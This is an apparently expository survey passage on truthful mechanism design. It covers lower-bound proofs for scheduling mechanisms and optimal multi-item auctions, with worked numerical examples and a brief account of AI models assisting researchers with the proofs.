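The last step uses the Laplace transform, which multiplies a function by a decaying exponential and integrates. Let a and b be the transforms of A and B, with decay rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ for machine 1's times and $\gamma_1, \gamma_2$ for machine 2's. The transform of a slope is the decay rate times the transform of the function, provided the function is zero where the variable is zero, as A and B are. The two relations become

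$$\alpha_1 a + \gamma_1 b = 0, \qquad \alpha_2 a + \gamma_2 b = 0.$$

If $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 2$ and both γ's are 1, then a + b = 0 and 2a + b = 0, so both transforms are zero. They are also zero whenever the two equations are not multiples of each other, and by continuity they are zero for all positive rates. A function whose transform is always zero is itself zero, apart from a negligible set of inputs. The tasks therefore do not interact, and machine 1's share of task 1 does not depend on its own time for task 2, except at ties.

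The lemma needs two tasks as well as two machines, because one task would give only one equation for the two unknowns a and b.

### How padding produces the zero condition

A mechanism may not satisfy the zero condition. Anastasiadis and colleagues enforce it by adding a huge number of padding tasks, each taking no time on some machine, and averaging the mechanism's decisions over the number of padding tasks of each type and over the labels of the tasks. The padding tasks hardly change the best schedule. The average of truthful mechanisms is a truthful fractional mechanism, and its ratio is no worse.

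Suppose the number of padding tasks of each type varies between K and 2K, and one of the original tasks changes from taking 0 hours on machine 1 and 5 on machine 2 to taking 3 hours on machine 1 and 0 on machine 2. If a padding task also changes in the opposite direction, the collection of tasks stays the same, and so do the shares of all the other tasks. Changing the padding alone adds one padding task of one type and removes one of another, which moves the average share of any other task by at most 4/(K+1). This bound is 0.004 when K is 999, and it approaches zero as K grows.

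Padding also means that a task that one machine can do in no time must go entirely to that machine. If another machine got a fixed fraction of it, that machine would get the same fraction of more than K identical copies, and its working time would grow without limit while the best makespan stayed the same.

### From two tasks to the star

The lemma applies only to tasks that the root shares with the same leaf. A task shared with machine 2 could still affect one shared with machine 3, so in the proof the root shares ℓ parallel tasks with each leaf.

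Parallel tasks do not interact and the mechanism treats them alike, so raising the root's time for one of them changes the root's disutility by exactly 1/ℓ as much as raising it for all of them. The interaction between one task shared with machine 2 and one shared with machine 3 is then 1/ℓ² of the interaction between the two whole groups. The root's disutility is never more than its total time, so with 1-hour tasks the groups' interaction is at most 2ℓ hours. The interaction between the two single tasks is therefore at most 2/ℓ hours, or 0.002 hours if ℓ is 1,000.

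When one task per leaf appears together, the root therefore keeps at least a fraction $(1-1/\ell)^{n-2}$ of the total share it gets when the tasks appear separately. This fraction tends to 1 as ℓ grows. As in the deterministic proof, the root can then take on a 1-hour task of its own without losing any of its share of the star. It works for almost (n+1)/2 hours, while the best schedule takes 1 hour. With ten machines, the root does about half of nine shared tasks plus its own task, which takes about 5.5 hours.

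The disutility may jump as a leaf's time varies, and the lemma may fail at a jump. The proof avoids the jumps by setting the leaves' times slightly above 1 hour.

### Limiting how many tasks interact

Wang and colleagues consider all the machines at once. They describe a machine's share of a task as a sum of interactions. Suppose its share of task 1 is 0.5 when that is the only task, 0.6 when task 2 is added, 0.5 when task 3 is added instead, and 0.7 when both are added. The first-order interaction is 0.5. The second-order interactions are 0.1 for task 2 and 0 for task 3. The third-order interaction is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, the part of the share that arises only when all three tasks are present.

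They prove that for any truthful fractional mechanism with a finite ratio, there is another with essentially the same ratio and no interactions among n or more tasks. Padding again supplies a zero condition, and Laplace transforms turn the truthfulness conditions into equations. Every group of tasks has one unknown for each of the n machines and one equation for each task, so a group of at least n tasks has enough equations to force all its unknowns to zero.

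The second half of the proof does not use truthfulness. It takes a star in which the root shares L tasks with each leaf and has L tasks of its own, each taking 1/L hours, and assigns the machines to positions in the star at random. Each task appears with probability ρ. When ρ is tiny, usually at most one task appears. The root does half of that task on average if it is shared and all of it otherwise, so the root's expected working time is about ρ(n+1)/2.

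As ρ grows, many tasks appear, and the best schedule can spread them evenly, so its makespan is close to ρ. If L is large, this happens even when ρ is very small. The root's expected working time cannot fall close to ρ that quickly, because it is a polynomial in ρ whose degree is at most n − 1, whatever L is.

With three machines, the root's expected working time divided by ρ is a linear function of ρ that starts at 2, if we ignore the tiny shares that go to very slow machines. It cannot be negative before ρ reaches 1, so it is at least 1.98 at ρ = 0.01. If L is a million, the best schedule's expected makespan divided by ρ is at most 1.03 at ρ = 0.01. The ratio is therefore at least 1.92, and it approaches 2 as ρ shrinks and L grows.

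### Removing all interactions

Li starts with the same limit on interactions and then rules out the interactions that remain. With three machines, the probability that a machine gets task 1 is its probability when the task is alone plus one correction for each other task. Suppose we draw the times of the other tasks at random from some range and the average correction is 0.01. With 200 other tasks, the corrections would add up to 2 on average, but a probability can't exceed 1. Since the mechanism must work for any number of tasks, the average correction has to be zero. The same argument works for every range of times, so the corrections are zero for almost all inputs. With more machines, the sum of the corrections is a polynomial in the number of added tasks, and it must be constant because the probability always stays between 0 and 1.

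Li's locality theorem converts any mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a finite ratio for every number of tasks into a limiting collection of allocation rules with the same guarantee. Under these rules, a machine's probability of getting a task depends only on the times for that task, though the draws for different tasks may be correlated in any way. The simple argument about the star then applies, with slightly random times because the theorem allows a negligible set of exceptions.

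### Exact ratios for a few machines

| Machines | Best ratio for mechanisms truthful in expectation |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1.505996 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | between 3 and 3.28 |
| 6 | between 3.5 and 3.625 |
| 7 or more | (n+1)/2 |

Li proved these results. The values for two and three machines rely on computer checks in exact arithmetic, with 90,791 cases for three machines. The proof for seven or more machines does not need a computer.

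For two machines, the fractional mechanism achieves 1.5, so keeping tasks whole makes a small but real difference. Let f(x) be the probability that machine 1 gets a task that takes it x times as long as machine 2. The machines are treated alike, so f(x) + f(1/x) = 1. Suppose one task takes machines 1 and 2 the times 1 and s, and another takes them t and 1, with s < t. The best schedule takes at most 1 hour. Even with the best correlation, the expected makespan is

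$$1 + s f(s) + (t - 1 - s) f(t).$$

No f keeps this at or below 1.5 for all s and t. With s = 1, we have f(1) = ½, so f(t) must be zero for every t above 2, and therefore f(s) = 1 for every s below ½. Letting s approach ½, we find that f(t) must be zero for every t above 1.5, so f(s) = 1 for every s below 2/3. But with s = 0.6 and a large t, machine 2 gets both tasks and works for 1.6 hours. Li finds the f that comes closest, with a ratio about 0.006 above 1.5.

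### The part played by AI

Anastasiadis and colleagues say their November results grew out of extensive discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6, which helped develop and check the proof. Wang and colleagues say GPT-6 Astra helped with their proofs and writing, while they chose and organised the key ideas. Li says ChatGPT discovered the main proof, which Li then checked and revised. The September paper used no AI, according to its authors' November paper.

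### What the proofs reveal about truthful mechanisms

The November proofs use the separation lemma in place of the deterministic proof's classification of rules for two machines and two tasks, and the argument about parallel tasks in place of the Box Theorem.

They also come closer than the earlier proofs to a general statement about truthful mechanisms. If some truthful fractional mechanism has a finite ratio for every number of tasks, there is another with almost no interaction between tasks and essentially the same ratio. To find the best possible ratio, researchers can therefore ignore the complicated mechanisms. Li found the exact value for two machines this way, by searching over the function f instead of all truthful mechanisms.

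This describes the replacement mechanism and not the original, so it is not a characterisation. In the proof by Anastasiadis and colleagues, the replacement depends only on what the original does on inputs with an enormous number of padding tasks. If a designer used one mechanism for up to 100 tasks and a different one for more, the replacement would not depend on the first. The proofs by Li and by Wang and colleagues instead get the replacement from a fixed-point theorem, which shows that some truthful mechanism with a given guarantee is unchanged by padding. That mechanism may share only its guarantee with the original.

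The replacement also does not distinguish whole tasks from split ones. Averaging a deterministic mechanism over many padded inputs generally produces a fractional mechanism, and fractional mechanisms can achieve an approximation ratio of (n+1)/2. The method therefore cannot prove the lower bound of n for deterministic mechanisms, and the proof of that bound still needs the Box Theorem.

Finally, the replacement exists only if the guarantee holds for every number of tasks. If a designer knows there will never be more than, say, three tasks, the mechanism has no guarantee on the padded inputs, so the argument does not apply and links between tasks might still improve the ratio.

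## Why are revenue-maximising auctions for several items hard to find?

No auction can guarantee a good share of the highest possible revenue for every set of values, because any price is too high for some bidders and too low for others. Researchers therefore assume that the seller knows the probability distribution of each bidder's values, and look for the truthful mechanism with the highest expected revenue. Myerson solved this problem for one item in 1981. Nobody has a general solution for two items, even with a single buyer, although all the truthful mechanisms are known in that case. Below, bidders are additive and their values are independent unless stated otherwise.

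### Myerson's auction for one item

Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. Suppose the seller slightly raises the share that type v receives. Type v then pays v for each extra unit. But by the payment formula, an agent's utility is the sum of the shares at all lower values, so every type above v now pays less. Type v has weight f(v) and the types above it have weight 1 − F(v), so the net gain, per unit sold to type v, is

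$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

A bidder with value v has virtual value φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F is the distribution of the bidder's value and f is its density. If a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing, the expected revenue of any truthful one-item auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The best auction therefore gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeps it if all virtual values are negative. This rule is monotone if φ increases with v. If φ does not, Myerson averages it over certain ranges of values and treats all values within a range alike.

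For values uniform between 0 and 1, φ(v) = 2v − 1, which is negative below ½, so the revenue-maximising auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of ½. If two bidders value the item at 0.9 and 0.6, the first wins and pays 0.6. If they value it at 0.9 and 0.3, the first wins and pays 0.5. If they value it at 0.4 and 0.3, the seller keeps the item. With two bidders, the reserve raises the expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

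The bidder with the highest value does not always win, because the seller favours the weaker bidder to make the stronger one pay more. Suppose the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 2, so that their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If the first bidder values the item at 0.8 and the second values it at 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the first bidder wins at a price of 0.7.

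The derivation relies on having only one parameter. The types lie on a line, so selling to type v raises the utility of exactly the types above it. Also, if no type gains by posing as a neighbouring type, none gains by posing as a distant one, so the seller only has to check neighbours.

Lotteries do not increase the maximum revenue when there is one buyer and one item. The earlier menu "half for 2, everything for 7" gives every type the same expected share and payment as a coin toss between a price of 4 and a price of 10. Its revenue is the average of the revenues at those two prices, so one of them earns at least as much. Any menu for one item is likewise equivalent to a random choice among fixed prices.

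### One buyer and two items

For an additive buyer with two items, every truthful mechanism corresponds to a convex utility function U whose slopes are the buyer's shares, as in the form that Koutsoupias presents. The revenue is the value of what the buyer gets minus her utility, so the seller's problem is to maximise the average of

$$v\cdot\nabla U(v) - U(v)$$

over all convex U with slopes between 0 and 1. The candidates are explicit, but most of them are not mixtures of simple price lists.

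A seller of two unrelated items can earn more by selling them together than by selling each at its best price. Hart and Nisan (2012) show this in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* with a buyer who values each item at 1 or 2 with equal chance. Either price earns an average of 1 per item, so selling the items separately earns 2. If the seller offers only the pair, at a price of 3, the buyer accepts unless both values are 1, so the average revenue is 3 × ¾ = 2.25. The total value is less spread out, relative to its average, than the individual values, so one price can capture more of it.

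Bundling can also earn less than selling the items separately. If each item's value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, selling them separately earns 1 on average, and selling them only as a pair earns at most ¾. If each value is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, both methods earn 4/3, but a menu that offers either item for 2 and both for 3 earns 13/9. If each value is uniform between 0 and 1, the best menu offers either item for 2/3 and both for about 0.86, and it earns 0.549, compared with 0.5 for selling separately.

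To prove that no menu beats 2.25 in the first example, we need virtual values for two items. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains a method by Cai, Devanur and Weinberg for constructing them. We give each type a weight equal to its probability, here ¼. We then send that weight, plus any weight the type receives, either to types it might pose as or out of the system. If type t receives weight λ from a type that values an item at d more, t's virtual value for that item falls by λd divided by t's probability. However we route the weight, the highest expected virtual value the seller could collect is an upper bound on the revenue.

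Let 1/8 flow from type (2, 2) to each of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Those two types then have 3/8 each, all of which flows to (1, 1), and everything at (1, 1) flows out. The virtual values are as follows.

| Type | Virtual value of item 1 | Virtual value of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | ½ |
| (1, 2) | ½ | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −½ | −½ |

The seller does best by selling both items to every type except (1, 1), which gives ¼ × (4 + 2½ + 2½) = 2.25. The bundle earns the same amount, so it is optimal.

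If the weight at (2, 1) and (1, 2) had gone straight out instead of through (1, 1), the bound would have been 2.75, which is valid but too high to prove that selling the bundle is optimal. With one item, the weight moves along a line from each value to its neighbour. With two items, a type such as (2, 2) has several neighbours below it, and the best route depends on the whole distribution, for which nobody has a general formula.

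### Lotteries, falling revenue and infinite menus

With two items, lotteries can earn more than any list of fixed prices. Hart and Nisan use an example from Hart and Reny in which a buyer's value for each item is independently 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The best menu lets the buyer pay 1 for a half chance of getting whichever item they choose, or 4 for both items. It brings in about 3.39 on average, compared with 3.33 from selling the items separately and 3.22 from selling them only as a bundle.

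The lottery tickets earn money from types (1, 2) and (2, 1), who would not pay 4 for the pair. If the seller offered them a whole item for 2 instead, type (1, 4) would also take that offer, because it would gain 2 from it and only 1 from the pair. The half chance is worth less to (1, 4), who gains 1 from either option and can still buy the pair. (As is usual in this literature, a buyer who is indifferent picks the option that is better for the seller.)

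Hart and Reny also found that the maximum revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise. Suppose the buyer's values for the two items are correlated as follows.

| Type | Probability | Buys | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | item 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0.1 | item 2 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 0.3 | both | 4 |

The menu offers item 1 for 1, item 2 for 2 and both for 4, and its expected revenue is 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 2. Suppose type (1, 2) now values item 1 at 2 instead of 1. If the menu stays the same, this type switches from item 2 to item 1 and pays 1 instead of 2, so the revenue falls to 1.9.

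No other menu does better. Let x be the probability that (1, 0) gets item 1, and y the probability that (2, 2) gets item 2. Type (2, 2) can pose as (1, 0), so its utility is at least x. Type (2, 3) can pose as (2, 2), so its utility is at least x + y. Subtracting these utilities from the types' values, we find that the revenue is at most

$$0.6x + 0.1(2 + 2y - x) + 0.3(5 - x - y) = 1.7 + 0.2x - 0.1y,$$

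which is never more than 1.9. With one item this cannot happen, because at any fixed price a buyer with a higher value is at least as likely to buy.

Even for two items, the best menu can need uncountably many entries, as Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) note in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*. A finite menu gives a utility surface made of flat pieces, but the best surface may be curved in places, where each type gets a slightly different lottery.

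### Computing and approximating the optimum

If the value of each item can take only a few known amounts, the best mechanism is the solution of a linear program whose variables are the shares and payments of each type. The program grows very quickly with the number of items, since a buyer with K possible values for each of m items has $K^m$ types. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos proved in 2014 that finding the best mechanism is #P-hard for one buyer whose items each have two possible values, if the items have different distributions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

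Liu and colleagues proved that the problem is still #P-hard when all items have the same distribution, if the number of possible values can grow. Their proof starts from a case where two prices bring in the same revenue. Suppose a buyer values each of two items at 1.5 or 2.5 with equal chance. The pair always sells at a price of 3 and sells with probability ¾ at a price of 4, so either price brings in 3 on average. Liu and colleagues then add some rare values between 1.5 and 2.5. A buyer whose values are all rare accepts the higher price only if those values add up to at least that price.

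The optimal mechanism here sells all the items together at one of two prices. With many items, the better price depends on how many combinations of rare values reach a certain total, and counting them is #P-hard. The hard part of the proof is showing that no complicated menu earns more than the better of these prices. The computational hardness therefore comes from finding the right price, not from the form of the menu.

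Simple menus still guarantee a good share of the best revenue. For two independent items, Hart and Nisan proved that selling them separately brings in at least half of it, and at least 73% if the items have the same distribution. Giannakopoulos and Hahn found that the exact guarantee in the second case is about 78%. With m independent items, the share from selling separately can fall to order 1/log m, and the share from selling only the bundle can fall to 1/m. But Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* (2014) that the better of the two always brings in at least one sixth of the best revenue, whatever the number of items. Giannakopoulos and Hahn raised this guarantee to 40% and gave an example in which the better of the two brings in no more than about 46%.

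These guarantees require the buyer's values for the items to be independent. Hart and Nisan note that if the values are correlated, even the best menu of fixed prices may bring in an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal revenue.

### Several bidders

With several bidders, the menus offered to different bidders must also be compatible, so that no item is sold twice. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, found the first closed formula for the maximum revenue in a case with several bidders and several items. In that case, any number of bidders compete for two items, and each value is independently either a low amount a or a high amount b, with the same probabilities for everyone.

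In Yao's auction for two bidders and two items, each value is 1 or 2 with equal chance. If the other bidder reports 1 for both items, a bidder can buy the pair for 3. Otherwise she can buy each item for 2, and a rule based on the reports settles who gets an item that both want. The expected revenue is 3.125, compared with 3 from selling the items separately and 2.8125 from selling them only as a pair. If the high value is 3 or more instead of 2, selling the items separately is optimal.

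Liu and colleagues extended this to any number of bidders and items, still with two possible values. An item that anyone values highly goes to a bidder who does, so the only difficult items are those that everyone values at the low amount. Bidders are ranked by the number of items that they alone value highly, and the top-ranked bidder gets all the low-value items, provided that her virtual value for them is positive.

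Suppose Ada and Ben compete for four items worth 1 or 2 with equal chance. Ada values items 1 and 2 highly, Ben values item 3 highly, and nobody values item 4 highly. Ada's count is 2 and Ben's is 1. Ada's virtual value for item 4 is

$$1 - \frac{\Pr[R>2]}{\Pr[R=2]} = 1 - \frac{1/8}{3/8} = \frac23,$$

where R is the number of items she values highly among items 1, 2 and 4. She therefore gets item 4 too. If ties go to Ada, she would also have got all three items with a count of 1, so she pays what they would then be worth to her, which is 4. Ben pays 2 for item 3.

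The count turns each bidder's list of values into a single number, to which Myerson's method then applies. The resulting auction uses no randomness, yet it earns at least as much as any randomised truthful auction. No such count is known when there are more than two possible values. If the number of possible values can grow, finding the best truthful auction for several bidders is #P-hard even for two items.

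### Learned auctions

Since theory offers so few formulas, some researchers train neural networks to find good auctions, using three main designs. RegretNet computes allocations and payments from all the reports. It never allocates an item twice, but bidders may still gain slightly from lying. Other networks search among affine maximisers, which are exactly truthful but exclude many good auctions. GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, learns a menu for each bidder and so can represent any truthful auction, but its prices must be adjusted after training so that two bidders don't choose the same item.

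GemNet reproduces Yao's formula without being given it. In experiments with up to eight bidders and ten items, its auctions earned more revenue than the affine maximisers in every setting tested.

A learned auction shows that a certain revenue is possible, but not how close that revenue is to the maximum. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, compute an upper bound to compare it with. They train a network to choose the route of the weights in the method of Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, with a separate route for each bidder and each combination of the others' reports. The network is designed so that no weight gets lost, so every route it produces gives a valid bound, even if training stops too early. They also prove that, for uniform values, a bound computed from a grid of values can be converted into one for the whole range.

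| Two bidders, two items, values uniform between 0 and 1 | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Myerson's auction for each item separately | 0.833 |
| GemNet | 0.876 |
| Upper bound for truthful auctions | 0.892 |
| RegretNet | 0.908 |

GemNet is therefore within 1.8% of the optimum. RegretNet's revenue is above the upper bound for truthful auctions, and the excess comes from bidders' remaining incentives to lie. For three bidders and two items, GemNet earns 1.079 and the bound is 1.120. A linear program could give exact answers for a grid of values, but Jiang and colleagues could not solve it for 12 or more values per item.

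Compatibility is still the obstacle to solving larger problems. *BundleFlow* (2025) trains menus for a single bidder whose values for bundles need not be additive. GemNet's price adjustment could in principle extend it to several bidders, but the grid of possible values grows exponentially with the number of items and becomes far too large. Correlation between bidders is another difficulty, even with only one kind of item to sell. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the average revenue gap was 0.67% for the learned auction and 5.1% for the standard auction that charges all winners the highest losing bid, with the best reserve price.

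### Truthful on average

A seller who knows the distribution of values could use a weaker definition of truthfulness, called Bayesian incentive compatibility. It requires only that honesty be best for each agent on average over the other agents' types, assuming the others report honestly. With one item, the seller gains nothing from the weaker definition, because Myerson's auction is optimal under both.

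Yao showed that a seller of two items can gain. In the example with two bidders and values of 1 or 2, the best auction that is truthful on average brings in 3.1875, which is 2% more than the best truthful one. It differs from that auction in two cases:

- If both bidders value the same item at 2 and the other at 1, each gets half of both items for 1.5. The truthful auction sells only the item that they value at 2.
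- If one bidder values both items at 2 and the other values only one of them at 2, the first gets both items for 3.75 instead of 4.

Suppose Ada's type is (2, 2) and Ben's is (1, 2). If Ada reports her type honestly, her utility is 0.25. If she poses as (1, 2), she gets half of both items for 1.5, and her utility is 0.5. But if Ben's type is (2, 1), the same lie gets her only item 2, for 2, and her utility is 0. The lie makes no difference to her utility if Ben's type is (1, 1) or (2, 2). Because the first two cases are equally likely, and the discount in the second is just large enough, she does equally well on average whether or not she lies. The auction therefore does not have to remove her incentive to lie in the first case.

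Yao also proved that in this family of examples the two definitions give the same revenue only when selling the items separately is optimal. Yao had shown earlier, in *An n-to-1 Bidder Reduction for Multi-item Auctions and its Applications* (2014), that if all values are independent, auctions that are truthful under the stronger definition can always earn at least a constant fraction of the best revenue under the weaker one. If the bidders' values are correlated, the ratio between the two revenues can be unbounded, even for one item and two bidders.

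The weaker requirement also makes closed formulas easier to find. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, start from a route for the weights, give each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and check whether the result is truthful on average. If it is, and honest bidders do not lose money on average, the auction is optimal. With two possible values, this gave them formulas for three new cases:

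- any number of identical bidders and identically distributed items;
- two identically distributed items and bidders with different distributions;
- identical bidders and two items with different distributions.

In the last case, the best route takes one of seven forms, depending on the probabilities and the number of bidders. They also proved that with one buyer and any finite distributions, selling everything as one bundle is optimal if all the values are large enough.

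The best auction is also easier to compute if it only has to be truthful on average over the other bidders' reports. For two items, a fast algorithm finds it, whereas finding the best auction that is truthful whatever the others report is #P-hard. Truthfulness on average depends only on what each report gets a bidder on average, while the stricter requirement imposes separate conditions for each combination of the others' reports. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders.

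### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, determined when the two definitions are always interchangeable. Let u(t, x) be the value of prize x to type t, with finitely many types and prizes. The number of agents, the possible outcomes and the agents' independent type distributions can be anything, and an outcome may give an agent a lottery over prizes. The question is whether every mechanism that is truthful on average has a truthful replacement with the same expected total value and the same expected utility for every type of every agent. Such a replacement would also bring in the same expected revenue. Whitmeyer proved that one always exists if and only if

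$$u(t,x) = M(t)\,f(x) + m(t) + g(x).$$

The term m(t) does not depend on the prize, so it cannot affect what an agent wants to report. The term g(x) is the same for all types. So types can differ in their preferences only through the single number M(t). For one item, M(t) is the value and f(x) is the share.

Any three types and three prizes, with one of each as a baseline, give a two-by-two table. Each entry is the amount another type gains when the baseline prize is replaced with another prize, minus the baseline type's gain from the same replacement. The formula holds for a domain exactly when every such table has determinant zero. It fails for an additive bidder for two items. With type (0, 0) and the prize "nothing" as baselines, the types (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the prizes "item 1" and "item 2" give a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1.

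Domains with only two types or only two prizes always satisfy the formula. With at least three of each, the values that satisfy it form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen domain almost surely does not satisfy it.

If the formula holds, Whitmeyer merges all types with the same M(t) and applies a 2013 theorem by Gershkov and others, which provides the truthful replacement for one-dimensional types. If it fails, an example with three types and three outcomes shows why a replacement may not exist. Each agent is equally likely to be of type X, Y or Z. Agent 1's values are as follows, and agent 2's are the negatives of these.

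| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With X and a as the baselines, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2 × (−1) = 3. The mechanism selects these outcomes:

| | Agent 2 is X | Agent 2 is Y | Agent 2 is Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is X | a | a | b |
| Agent 1 is Y | c | a | b |
| Agent 1 is Z | c | a | a |

Agent 1 pays 2 when agent 1 has type Y and agent 2 has type Z. When both have type Z, agent 1 pays 1 and agent 2 pays 2. Otherwise, nobody pays. The expected total value is 2/3, the highest possible.

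If agent 1 has type Y and reports it honestly, it gets 2 against X, 0 against Y and −1 against Z, an average of 1/3. If it poses as X, it gets 0, 0 and 1, also an average of 1/3. This lie would gain it 2 against Z and lose it 2 against X. No other lie does better than honesty on average, so the mechanism is truthful on average. Agent 1's types X and Z have an average utility of zero, as do all types of agent 2.

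Now suppose that honesty has to be best against each type of agent 2 separately, with the same outcomes:

- Against Z, type X gets b, which is worth 1 more to Y than to X. Y's utility must therefore be at least 1 higher than X's.
- Against X, type Z gets c, which is worth 1 more to Y than to Z. Y's utility must be at least 1 higher than Z's, and Z's must be at least as high as X's.
- Against Y, the outcome is always a, so Y's utility must be at least as high as X's.

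Y must then have at least 2/3 more than X on average, but the mechanism gives it only 1/3 more, so no payments can make these outcomes truthful while keeping the agents' average utilities unchanged.

Changing the outcomes does not help either. Whitmeyer adds up eight conditions of this kind, four for each agent, and finds that any truthful mechanism with the same average utilities has an expected total value of at most 5/9, so its revenue is at most 4/9, compared with 5/9 for the original. VCG is truthful and reaches a total value of 2/3, but it leaves Y with 1 more than X on average.

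The types here have no common order. Ranked by how much they prefer b to a, they are Z, X, Y, but ranked by how much they prefer c to a, they are X, Z, Y. Type Y is therefore tempted to pose as X directly under the first order and by way of Z under the second. With a single number M(t) for each type, the order is the same whatever the other agent reports.

Whitmeyer's condition for one-parameter domains is stricter than single-crossing. The earlier domain, in which type t values one outcome at t², another at √t and the rest at zero, is single-crossing, but the formula fails there because the determinant for types 1, 4 and 9 is 15 × 2 − 1 × 80 = −50.

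The difference comes from lotteries. Getting the second outcome for certain is worth 0.96 more to type 1 than a 4% chance of the first, and 1.36 more to type 4, but 0.24 less to type 9. The middle type has the strongest preference for the certain outcome, so the types no longer stay in order once the mechanism hands out lotteries. Truthfulness on average always involves lotteries, even if the mechanism uses no randomness, because an agent does not know the other agents' types when it reports its own.
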